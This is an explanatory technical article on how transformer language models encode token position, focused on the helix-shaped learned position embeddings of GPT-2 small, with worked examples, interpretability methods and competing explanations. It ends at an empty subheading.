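# How Small Transformers Represent and Infer Token Position

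## Why does a transformer need information about token position?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, by letting each element draw on the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 use a version of it to predict how a text continues. These models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). A token's position is its index in the input. In an example from *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023), GPT-2 receives the prompt "Hello my name is Adam" as six tokens. The first, at position 0, is an end-of-text token that users customarily add as a start token. "Hello" is at position 1, "my" is at position 2, and so on up to "Adam" at position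 5.

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words, so a model with access to the words but not their order would have to continue both in the same way. Earlier recurrent networks avoided this problem by processing tokens one at a time, in order. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and its central operation, attention, gives the same results for any token order unless something else in the model marks the order.

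### The parts of the model

The model first looks up a vector for each token. Every layer then reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A GPT-2 layer consists of an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

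Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into weights: it raises $e$ to each score and divides by the sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then averages the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

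$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from.

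The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream.

Before either step, LayerNorm centres and rescales the vector. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

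$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Doubling every entry of $x$ doubles both $x-\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. A layer therefore cannot use the overall length of the residual vector to get information about position or anything else, but it can use the vector's direction, which includes the relative sizes of its components.

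Much of the research on position concerns GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four models in Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a common software version, lists 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers, so each head's queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons, as in the model's predecessor, described by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The longest input is 1,024 tokens. The 2019 paper gives a count of 117 million parameters, but the original counts were wrong according to OpenAI's notes to its code, in a copy on DagsHub, and model code on GitHub gives 124 million.

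### Attention without a mask ignores order

We can see the problem in an attention head small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each query, key and value is a single number, so that $d_k=1$, and each word's numbers depend only on the word itself.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Output without a mask, either order | Output with a mask, "dog bites man" | Output with a mask, "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
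| dog | 0 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| bites | 1 | ln 2 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| man | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Without a mask, multiplying the query for "bites" by the three keys gives scores of 0 for "dog", ln 2 for "bites" and 0 for "man". The exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, so the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the output is 24/4 + 0 + 12/4 = 9. This calculation doesn't use the words' positions. The head outputs 12, 9, 6 for "dog bites man" and 6, 9, 12 for "man bites dog". Each word has the same output in both sentences, so the vector for "bites" doesn't show who bit whom.

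Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, gives the general proof. Let $S$ be the matrix of scores, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. If $P$ reorders the input tokens, the queries, keys and values change places in the same way, and $S$ becomes $PSP^{T}$. Softmax works along each row, so rearranging before or after it makes no difference:

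$$\text{softmax}(PSP^{T})\,PV=P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,P^{T}PV=P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,V.$$

The last step uses $P^{T}P=I$. The right-hand side is the original output with its rows reordered. This property is called permutation equivariance. LayerNorm and the MLP apply the same function at every position, so a stack of any number of layers is also permutation equivariant.

Without position information, a transformer can make much worse predictions. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained an unmasked model to fill in missing words. Without any positional encoding, it reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where 1 is perfect) of 147, compared with about 4 for the same design with learned position vectors.

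### The causal mask breaks the symmetry

Unlike the unmasked example, GPT-2 uses a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. GPT-2 is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, and without the mask it could use the token it is supposed to predict. The software applies the mask by setting each forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight zero.

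The last two columns of the table show the effect. At the start of "dog bites man", "dog" can attend only to itself, so it outputs its own value, 24. At the end of "man bites dog", it averages all three values and outputs 12. The output for "bites" is 8 when "dog" precedes it and 4 when "man" does.

The causal mask blocks the same cells of the score matrix whichever tokens fill the positions. Reordering the tokens moves the scores but not the blocked cells, so $P$ no longer factors out in the proof. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, credit Tsai and colleagues (2019) with showing that causal attention lacks the symmetry.

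However, a single masked layer recovers only part of the order. In "bites dog man", the output for "man" is still 6, because the last token attends to the same three words whatever the order of the first two. But the output for "dog" has changed from 24 to 12, and the output for "bites" from 8 to 0. A second attention layer uses these changed outputs, so the order of the earlier words can affect the final prediction. The mask alone therefore makes order available in principle, and models trained with no positional encoding do recover position. It is still common practice to provide position explicitly.

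### Four positional encodings

GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings, stored in a table with one vector per position. At the input, the model adds each token's position vector to the token's own vector. In GPT-2 small, the table has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, or 786,432 parameters, less than 1% of the model. OpenAI's code, in a copy on DagsHub, fills the table with small random numbers before training. At that stage, row 500 is no more related to row 501 than to row 3, so any pattern in the finished table comes from training, including the approximate helix that the rows form. The model can't take more than 1,024 tokens at once because the table has no row for a 1,025th.

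Adding position to content has a useful consequence for the attention scores. Write $x_i$ for the token vector at position $i$ and $p_i$ for the position vector, both as rows, and let $M=W_QW_K^{T}$. As Halvdansson shows, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ then splits into four terms:

$$(x_i+p_i)M(x_j+p_j)^{T}=x_iMx_j^{T}+x_iMp_j^{T}+p_iMx_j^{T}+p_iMp_j^{T}.$$

The final term doesn't depend on the tokens, so it has the same value in every text. A head in which this term dominates will attend by position, whatever the words are. The terms don't separate quite this cleanly in GPT-2, because LayerNorm first divides each sum by a number that depends on both the token and the position.

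The original transformer added vectors too, but a formula fixed them in advance. In this sinusoidal encoding, each pair of entries is a sine and a cosine of the position $p$:

$$PE_{(p,2i)}=\sin(\omega_i p),\qquad PE_{(p,2i+1)}=\cos(\omega_i p),\qquad \omega_i=10000^{-2i/d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the model. Each pair is a point moving round a circle at its own speed, and the slowest takes about 63,000 positions to go round. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves the property that motivated the choice. Since $\sin(\omega(p+k))=\sin(\omega p)\cos(\omega k)+\cos(\omega p)\sin(\omega k)$, and similarly for the cosine, a step of $k$ positions is a linear operation on the pair, in fact a rotation, and the same one wherever the step begins. Vaswani and colleagues hypothesised that this would make it easy to learn to attend by relative position. They also tried a learned table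 and got nearly identical translation results, which is some evidence that training can find an adequate encoding without help, though it says nothing about whether the two look alike inside.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, instead of adding position vectors. Each head has its own fixed penalty rate, so some heads concentrate on nearby tokens more strongly than others.

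Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, also acts inside attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the dot product of a rotated query at position $i$ and a rotated key at position $j$ is $(R_iq)\cdot(R_jk)=q\cdot(R_{j-i}k)$, which depends on position only through the distance $j-i$. Newer models such as Mistral 7B use RoPE and have no table of position vectors.

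### How researchers look for position inside a model

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variance along each direction. If three directions account for nearly all of the variance, the vectors lie close to a three-dimensional space, and a plot in that space loses little. PCA does not show whether the model uses those directions, and a direction with little variance can still matter because a later weight matrix can amplify it. The result also depends on which vectors are included. Yedidia cautions that PCA on the first 100 positions finds a different three-dimensional space from PCA on the whole table, so the plot of the first 100 positions is not an enlarged section of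 the full plot.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from another model's internal vectors. Haviv and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the output of each transformer layer to predict the token's position, from 0 to 1,023, and measured how far off its predictions were on average. They kept the language model's weights fixed, so training the probe could not add position information to the model. If the probe succeeds, the layer's output contains position information in a form the probe can extract, but later layers may not use it.

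A probe can also appear to have found position when it has only memorised which tokens tend to occur early in the training texts. Zuo and colleagues guarded against this by training their probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and testing it on the digits 0 to 4. A probe's failure is weak evidence that position information is absent, because a larger probe, or one with more training data, might have succeeded.

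In a separate test of whether a model uses order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a chosen token and found that the model predicted that token far worse. This shows that the model depends on order, but not necessarily on the absolute position that the probe decoded, because shuffling also breaks up phrases that a model could follow by relative order alone.

Ablation more directly tests what a model uses. Researchers remove or alter one part of the model, such as a head, a neuron or a set of directions in the residual stream, and measure how the predictions change. They may set the part's output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or substitute its output from a different text. If the predictions get worse, they depended on the part, at least under that alteration. The choice of alteration matters because zeroing an output can put later layers in a state that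 never occurred in training, which may itself cause some of the damage.

A small effect is harder to interpret, because when two parts of a model carry the same information, removing either one may change little even if the model needs at least one of them. This may be true of position in GPT-2, where the learned table and the causal mask are both possible sources of position information, and removing the table leaves the mask in place.

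## What shape do GPT-2's learned position vectors form?

In the trained GPT-2 small, nearby rows of the position table are similar, and plotting the rows in three well-chosen dimensions gives a curve that looks like a helix. Anyone can check this from the published weights without running the model. The helix accounts for most but not all of the variation in the table, and some other models with learned position tables show no such pattern.

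### Waves in single columns

Values in the more active of the table's 768 columns rise and fall smoothly with position, roughly like a sine wave and sometimes more like a triangle wave, with small irregularities. It is unclear whether the model uses these irregularities or they are noise.

Several people noticed parts of this pattern before anyone described the whole. Yedidia's July 2023 post, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, mentions both a Reddit post about the sine-like columns and Lukas Finnveden's earlier observation of a periodic pattern in the cosine similarity between rows. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) credit both Scherlis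 (2022) and Yedidia with establishing the helix.

The columns fall into two distinct groups by how much they vary across positions. A minority have large waves, while the majority stay close to zero. *Positional encoding visualization* (2022) reports about 200 active columns in GPT-2 and about 40 in BERT, an unmasked model that learns by filling in missing words, but warns that such counts depend heavily on the plot settings.

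### The helix and its formula

Yedidia applied PCA to the rows and found that three directions account for about 90% of their variance in GPT-2 small. Along those directions, the rows trace a helix from the earliest positions to the last. An ideal helix has the formula

$$p_t \approx m + r\cos(\omega t+\varphi)\,u + r\sin(\omega t+\varphi)\,v + a\,(t-t_0)\,w.$$

Here $p_t$ is the row for position $t$, $m$ is the centre of the curve, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine and sine terms move the point round a circle of radius $r$ in the plane of $u$ and $v$. Each position step turns it by the angle $\omega$, and $\varphi$ sets the angle at position 0. The last term moves the point along $w$ by a distance $a$ per position, measured from the middle position $t_0$. If a helix made two turns over the whole table, $\omega$ would be about 0.7 degrees.

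This formula idealises the plots; Yedidia did not fit an equation to them. If $a$ were 0, the curve would be a circle, and two positions a full turn apart would have the same vector. If $r$ were 0, it would be a straight line, which Yedidia suggests a human engineer might have built, since one number is enough to store an index. It is still an open question why training produces a coil instead.

The formula also explains the earlier observations. Column $j$ of the table contains

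$$m_j + r\sqrt{u_j^2+v_j^2}\,\cos(\omega t+\varphi-\theta_j) + a\,w_j\,(t-t_0),$$

where the angle $\theta_j$ depends on $u_j$ and $v_j$. This is a wave plus a steady slope. A column is nearly flat if $u$, $v$ and $w$ all have small entries there. For the similarity between rows, we subtract the centre and take the dot product of rows $s$ and $t$:

$$(p_s-m)\cdot(p_t-m)=r^2\cos(\omega(s-t))+a^2(s-t_0)(t-t_0).$$

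The cosine term depends only on the distance between the positions and repeats after each full turn, which gives the periodic pattern that Finnveden saw.

The squared distance between positions $s$ and $t$ on the ideal helix is $4r^2\sin^2(\omega(s-t)/2)+a^2(s-t)^2$. This depends only on $s-t$, so positions 10 and 15 are exactly as far apart as positions 510 and 515. The same small turn and small shift along the axis take every position to the next one. The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding has a similar regularity, but it would need 384 separate circles in a model as wide as GPT-2 small.

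Three directions account for about 90% of the variance in the position table, but the model's predictions might depend on the remaining variance. One commenter on Yedidia's post asked whether a model could train with only three numbers per position, expanded to 768 by a fixed matrix. Yedidia replied that it would miss the 9% or so of the variance outside the three directions and might do worse. Neither reported trying it. Another direct test would be to smooth the table's rows and measure how much the model's predictions change.

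GPT-2's position vectors are also unusually concentrated, with 90% of their variance in three directions. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, ran PCA on the position tables of four BERT models and eight versions of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. The top three directions held between 23% and 28% of the variance in BERT and between 27% and 50% in ALBERT. These tables still have far fewer effective dimensions than the models' word embeddings. In the basic uncased BERT, the top ten directions hold 62% of the variance among position vectors but only 12% among word vectors.

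### Where the helix breaks down

Position 0 is always an outlier, and Yedidia leaves it out of the plots. Position 1,023, the last row, is also an outlier, but the post doesn't establish why.

ALBERT has the same two exceptions. Wennberg and Henter suggest this is because its inputs always begin and end with particular marker tokens, so training only ever uses the first and last position vectors with those tokens. We could add any vector to the first position's row and subtract it from the opening marker's embedding without changing the model's input. The same is true of the last row and the closing marker, so both rows are largely arbitrary. This could explain row 0 in GPT-2 only if nearly all training inputs began with the same token, and it can't explain row 1,023 because GPT-2 has no closing marker.

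The last row may differ from the others because it had little or no training. The causal mask prevents every other position from attending to position 1,023, so its row can affect only the prediction made there. If a training run feeds in 1,024 tokens and compares each prediction with the next token among them, the prediction at position 1,023 has nothing to be compared with, and the row gets no training signal. The table of a much smaller model fits this explanation. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* plots the rows of a two-layer model without MLPs and also finds a helix, with row 1,023 close to the origin. An untrained row would stay near the origin if it began small or if training gradually shrank unused weights.

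The first hundred or so positions also depart from the curve in OpenAI's models, so the early end of the helix looks frayed in the full plots. When Yedidia removed positions 0 to 99 and ran PCA again, the fraying disappeared and the three directions explained substantially more of the variance. A separate PCA on the early positions showed that they are spaced further apart than later ones. In the two-layer model, the vectors are longer at the start and then settle to a roughly constant length. The post about that model suggests that early positions might get more training, but doesn't test this.

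The pattern also varies between versions of GPT-2. Yedidia plotted nine versions, including OpenAI's four sizes and the five models that a Stanford group trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training set. Eight formed a clear helix, but OpenAI's largest model, GPT-2 XL, resembled one much less. The Stanford helices were shakier than OpenAI's, had more loops and had less of their variance in three directions. Removing the first hundred positions changed them very little, so the fraying seems to come from something specific to OpenAI's training and not from GPT-2's design. The design can't determine the number of loops either, since that also differs between the two groups.

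### Can a helix have vectors of constant length?

Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured the lengths of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large. After the first 100 positions, the lengths vary only moderately, so the vectors lie roughly on a hypersphere, the many-dimensional equivalent of a sphere's surface, where every point is the same distance from the origin.

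This is hard to square with a long, literal helix. If the centre $m$ is at the origin, the squared length of a vector on the ideal helix is

$$|p_t|^2=r^2+a^2(t-t_0)^2,$$

which is smallest in the middle of the table and grows towards both ends. Suppose that the three directions have equal variance. The vectors at the ends would then be about 58% longer than those in the middle. A centre away from the origin could reduce the relative difference by adding the same amount to every squared length, and a squat helix, with a short axis and a wide circle, would also have less variation.

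The circle's radius could also shrink towards the ends, offsetting the distance along the axis. One commenter on Yedidia's post noticed that the radius varies in some of the plots.

The apparent axis of the helix could also be part of a second, slower circle. A point could go quickly round one circle while making only half a turn round another in two further dimensions. Over that half turn, the cosine of the slow angle falls steadily from 1 to −1, which looks like movement along an axis in a three-dimensional plot. The sine rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so it varies less, and PCA puts most of it in a fourth direction that the plot leaves out. If the radii are equal and the point makes whole turns round the fast circle, the three leading directions still hold about 94% of the variance. The squared length of each vector is the sum of the two squared radii, so a plot could show a convincing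 helix even if every vector had the same length.

The leading patterns across positions in GPT-2's table of position vectors are close to sinusoids with different periods. In ALBERT, where Wennberg and Henter studied the frequencies directly, the leading components come in pairs, like the sine and cosine of one angle. The dominant frequencies in ALBERT's base model correspond to 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions. Three dimensions of GPT-2's table look like a helix, but a sum of a few circles, some of them incomplete, may describe the whole table better.

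### Other models with learned tables

With several circles of radius $r_k$ and angular step $\omega_k$, the dot product between centred rows becomes $\sum_k r_k^2\cos(\omega_k(s-t))$. If one circle dominates, similarity oscillates with distance. If many circles have comparable radii, their cosines go out of phase and largely cancel at long range, so similarity declines more steadily. This helps interpret the results of *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025), which measured cosine similarity between position vectors in several families of models. These included GPT-2, OPT, which was trained on general text, Galactica, which was trained on academic papers, and CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 for Python code.

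| Model | Similarity between position vectors as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all four sizes | Strong, smooth oscillation |
| OPT, 350 million parameters | Oscillation similar to GPT-2's |
| OPT, 125 million and 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion | No comparable periodic structure |
| Galactica, 125 million and 1.3 billion | Oscillation |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | Closer to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot, 110 million | Oscillation, with a different pattern from GPT-2 small |
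| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | Different from both the smaller CodeParrot and GPT-2 XL |
| GPT-2 small design, trained on neuroscience articles | Weak decline over about 450 tokens, then slightly negative, then near zero |

Model size alone can't explain the differences in the table. Galactica's oscillation disappears in the largest model, but in OPT only the second smallest of five models is periodic. The neuroscience models are the most informative case because they have the same architecture as GPT-2 small but lack its pattern, whether Luo and Love trained them on text in its normal order, backwards or shuffled. The data or the training procedure must therefore affect the shape, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the texts' subject matter from that of the amount of training.

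Luo and Love measured similarity over all dimensions and did not look for a helix in each model. This may be why GPT-2 XL counts as strongly periodic in their comparison even though its helix is the least clear in Yedidia's plots. The similarities can show an obvious wave even when three directions don't capture most of the variance. A model whose similarities don't oscillate may still have position vectors that form a smooth curve. For example, the steady decline in similarity in the largest Galactica model is compatible with a rotation too slow to complete a turn, or with a mixture of rotations at many speeds.

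Mistral 7B and Pythia also appear in discussions of the helix, but they aren't comparable to GPT-2 here because they use rotary embeddings (RoPE) and have no learned position table. A commenter on Yedidia's post plotted GPT-2 alongside Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M, and concluded that three dimensions were enough for GPT-2 while the other two used all of theirs. After another reader pointed out the difference, the commenter agreed that the plots for those two models probably showed the rotary embeddings instead.

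### Keeping position apart from the token

The sum of a token vector and a position vector could in principle be ambiguous. If the difference between two tokens' vectors equaled the difference between two positions' vectors, one token at the first position would produce the same input as the other token at the second. GPT-2 mostly avoids this because its position vectors vary along directions where its token vectors vary little.

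GPT-2's position and token tables mostly use different directions, as a comparison of their singular directions shows. Singular directions are like PCA directions, but computed without first subtracting the mean. The position table is captured very well by its top 30 or so directions, whereas the token table spreads over many more. Those 30 position directions overlap mainly with the weakest token directions. Yedidia also plotted token and position vectors together along the three helix directions and found that the token vectors have little of their length there.

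The separation is imperfect because the position subspace overlaps slightly with the few strongest token directions. The average token vector probably explains this overlap. It points almost exactly along the strongest token direction, and it is large in many of the columns with strong position waves. The average is an offset shared by all tokens, so it does not help distinguish them, and the overlap may do little harm. It is unclear why the offset appears in those columns.

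GPT-2's strongest position directions are concentrated in perhaps 40 of the 768 columns, where the token vectors vary relatively little. The earlier estimate of 200 is higher because it counts every column with visible activity, not just those used by the few strongest directions. Orthogonality doesn't require this concentration, since two sets of vectors can be at right angles even if both use all 768 columns. Because of the concentration, adding the position and token vectors in GPT-2 is similar to storing position and content in separate parts of a longer vector.

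Gibson gives a limit for individual pairs: the largest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector is 0.15, and it involves a glitch token, one of a small group of odd vocabulary entries on which the model behaves strangely. To see how small this is, write $x$ for a token vector and $p$ for a position vector. The squared length of their sum is

$$|x+p|^2=|x|^2+|p|^2+2|x||p|\cos\theta,$$

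where $\theta$ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.15, ignoring the last term underestimates the length by at most about 7%, whatever the lengths of $x$ and $p$.

LayerNorm divides the sum of the token and position vectors by a number nearly proportional to the sum's length. If the token vector $x$ is orthogonal to the position vectors, and these all have length $C$, the sum has length $\sqrt{|x|^2+C^2}$, which depends on the token but not on its position. Gibson points out that, with stable position vector lengths, a token therefore makes almost the same contribution to the first attention layer at every position. The position vector's contribution still varies with the token, because it shrinks when the token vector is longer.

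The first layer's weights are consistent with this separation. Its query and key matrices respond strongly to the leading position directions, so its heads can use position in their attention scores. The MLP's input weights align closely with the leading token directions and are largely insensitive to the leading position directions. The learned scales in the first LayerNorm also reduce the columns with strong position waves. These patterns in the weights don't show how much the model's predictions depend on them.

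### The position pattern in later layers

In later layers, the outputs of attention heads and MLPs mix position with content, but we can estimate an average position part by running many texts through the model. Let $h_{i,t}$ be the residual vector at position $t$ in text $i$, at one chosen layer. We can write it as

$$h_{i,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_i+\text{resid}_{i,t}.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\text{ctx}_i$ is the average over all positions in text $i$, minus $\mu$. The residual part is what remains, and it includes most of the information about the particular token and how it relates to its neighbours.

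Suppose the residual stream is a single number. Text A has the values 5 and 9 at two positions, and text B has 1 and 3. The overall average is 4.5. The averages at the two positions are 3 and 6, so their position parts are −1.5 and 1.5. The averages of the two texts are 7 and 2, so their context parts are 2.5 and −2.5. For the second position in text A, the overall average plus the position and context parts is 4.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 8.5. The actual value is 9, so the residual part is 0.5.

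In GPT-2, on texts from OpenWebText, the position part of this split remains substantial and low-dimensional, with an estimated rank that averages between 11 and 12 across layers. It often traces a spiral. The context parts cluster by the subject of the text and are nearly orthogonal to the position parts. So the deeper layers also separate position from content, as the input tables do, although the helix changes in later layers when a prompt repeats a single token.

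Ning and colleagues found a similar pattern by a related method. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, from books published before 1919, through GPT-2 and recorded the residual stream in its middle layers. They scaled each vector to length 1, then averaged over passages and layers to get one vector per position. They reduced these vectors to six dimensions and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions. Every plot showed a clear curve through the positions, so three dimensions don't capture the pattern's full structure. The paper calls the model GPT-2 Large but numbers the layers from 0 to 11, which matches GPT-2 small, so it is unclear which model the plots are from.

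An average over texts includes everything that changes systematically with position, even effects that don't come from the position table. For instance, under the causal mask, a head at position 900 can average over many more tokens than a head at position 9. Ning and colleagues' plots of LLaMA-7B, which uses RoPE, suggest what such effects might look like. The early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later positions, and the pattern disappears after the first few dimensions. They could not tell whether this comes from RoPE or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows. The plots show no clear wave like GPT-2's, so the waves in GPT-2's middle layers probably come from its learned table, but a gradual drift across positions could also come from attention.

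## Why would training produce a helix?

Training changes GPT-2's position table only to improve next-token predictions, so it doesn't reward a helix directly. The shape could help attention heads compare positions. It could also be a side effect of fitting many positions into few dimensions, and PCA could make an ordinary smooth curve look more regular than it is. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each implies something different about the table.

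### Looking back a fixed number of tokens

Many patterns in text depend on nearby tokens and can occur anywhere in the input. For example, "York" is as likely to follow "New" at position 5 as at position 900. A head that finds the token $k$ places back would therefore be useful throughout the input, but it has only one set of weights. Those weights must relate position 5 to position $5-k$ in the same way as position 900 to position $900-k$.

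An ideal helix makes this possible. Measure each position vector from the centre of the curve, and let $x_t=r\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ and $y_t=r\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$ be its coordinates in the plane of the circle and $z_t=a(t-t_0)$ its coordinate along the axis. A step of $k$ positions is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+k}\\y_{t+k}\\z_{t+k}\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega k&-\sin\omega k&0&0\\ \sin\omega k&\cos\omega k&0&0\\0&0&1&ak\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\y_t\\z_t\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

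The upper left block rotates by the angle $\omega k$, and the lower right block adds $ak$ to the axis coordinate. No entry of the matrix depends on $t$, so the same rotation and translation apply at every $t$. The constant 1 is needed because matrix multiplication alone cannot add a fixed amount. In GPT-2, the learned shift in LayerNorm could supply such a constant.

Without any rotation, the circle coordinates of a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ have the dot product $r^2\cos(\omega(s-t))$, the source of the periodic similarity between rows. If a head first rotates the query's coordinates back by $k$ steps, $t-k$ takes the place of $t$ and the score becomes

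$$r^2\cos(\omega(s-t+k)).$$

This term depends only on the distance $s-t$ and peaks at $s=t-k$. If the head treated the axis in the same way, it would add $a^2(s-t_0)(t-k-t_0)$ to the score. This second term depends on where the query and key are in the input. It raises the scores of late keys when the query is late and of early keys when the query is early. A head that looks back the same distance from every position has to leave it out.

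The axis can still help if the query supplies a constant instead of its own axis coordinate. The axis then adds $bs = b(s-t)+bt$ to the score. Since $bt$ is the same for every key, it cancels in the softmax. The remaining term, $b(s-t)$, favors recent tokens, as in ALiBi. This could suppress the cosine's other peak one full turn earlier.

A straight line also has a uniform shift, since it is just a helix of radius 0. The difference is in the scores that a head can compute from it. If each position contributes a constant and a number proportional to its index, every possible score has the form

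$$\alpha+\beta s+\gamma t+\delta st.$$

For a given query, this score is a linear function of $s$, so no choice of weights can make it peak at a token between the first and the latest one the mask allows. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a model that compares the number of characters in a line with the line's maximum width. If each number were represented in only one dimension, a head could only multiply the two, and the product has no natural threshold at which the line is nearly full.

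The helix is one of several curves that allow a uniform shift. A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street answered a related question about designed positional encodings. If a linear operation on queries and keys depends only on the distance between tokens, then shifting by $j$ and then by $k$ must be the same as shifting by $j+k$. If the operation also varies continuously with distance, it is built from exponential growth or decay, rotation, and a shear, which makes one coordinate grow steadily with distance. The helix combines a rotation with a shear. Of the three, only rotation changes the vectors while keeping their lengths constant. The same algebra applies to learned position vectors if the same matrix takes each vector to the next, although training isn't guaranteed to produce such vectors.

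A slow helix, however, is not precise enough to pick out a single token. If it makes two turns over 1,024 positions, the cosine falls from 1 at the peak to 0.999925 one position away. A head would have to multiply the cosine by about 13,000 to give the target token $e$ times as much weight as its neighbour. One of the dominant circles in ALBERT makes 49 turns over 512 positions, and there a factor of about 6 is enough. So if GPT-2's heads attend to exactly the previous token using position alone, they probably need faster circles, which would be in the variance that the three-dimensional plot leaves out. The rotation argument is better at explaining why a table might consist of circles than why one slow helix dominates it.

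### Keeping positions apart without long vectors

The model must tell neighbouring positions apart despite noise from everything else in the residual stream. Suppose neighbours must be a distance $\delta$ apart to allow this. On a straight line, the first and last of 1,024 positions would be about $512\delta$ from the middle. On a single turn of a circle, the radius would be only about $163\delta$. Two turns would halve the radius to about $81\delta$, but positions a full turn apart would coincide unless the curve also moved along an axis, as a helix does.

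LayerNorm makes the straight line worse, because it discards length. Let $c$ be the length of the part of the input vector at right angles to the line, including the token's contribution. After rescaling, position $t$ is at the angle

$$\theta_t=\arctan\left(\frac{a(t-t_0)}{c}\right).$$

These angles cover less than half a turn, however long the line is, and they bunch up towards the ends. If the whole line covers 90 degrees, neighbours at the ends are half as far apart in angle as neighbours in the middle. If it covers 150 degrees, they are about one fifteenth as far apart. Because LayerNorm has bent the line into an arc, a head could now produce a peak between the first and last tokens. But with the 150-degree arc, a rotation that shifts attention back one position in the middle would shift it back about 15 near the ends.

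The token vector also interferes, because a longer one makes $c$ larger and moves every position on the line towards the middle. On a circle around the origin, rescaling changes the radius but not the angle, so the angle still gives the position. This is a good reason for a model with LayerNorm to store position as an angle, provided the token vectors stay out of the circle's plane, as they mostly do in GPT-2.

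At the other extreme, a model could give every position its own direction. GPT-2 small has more positions than dimensions, so the directions could not all be at right angles, and the token vectors also need some of the space. Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as a one-dimensional curve that bends repeatedly within a few dimensions, a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinct. They illustrate it with a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled closed curve, which in three dimensions looks like the seam of a baseball.

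GPT-2's position vectors fit this account in one respect, since their lengths vary only moderately after the first hundred positions. But a limit on length doesn't specifically favour a helix, because many other curves, such as a baseball seam, would also keep neighbouring positions apart in a small space. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a generic curve of this kind has no linear map that slides it along itself. That extra regularity would have to come from the need for a uniform look-back or from the data.

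### Sines and cosines from distance alone

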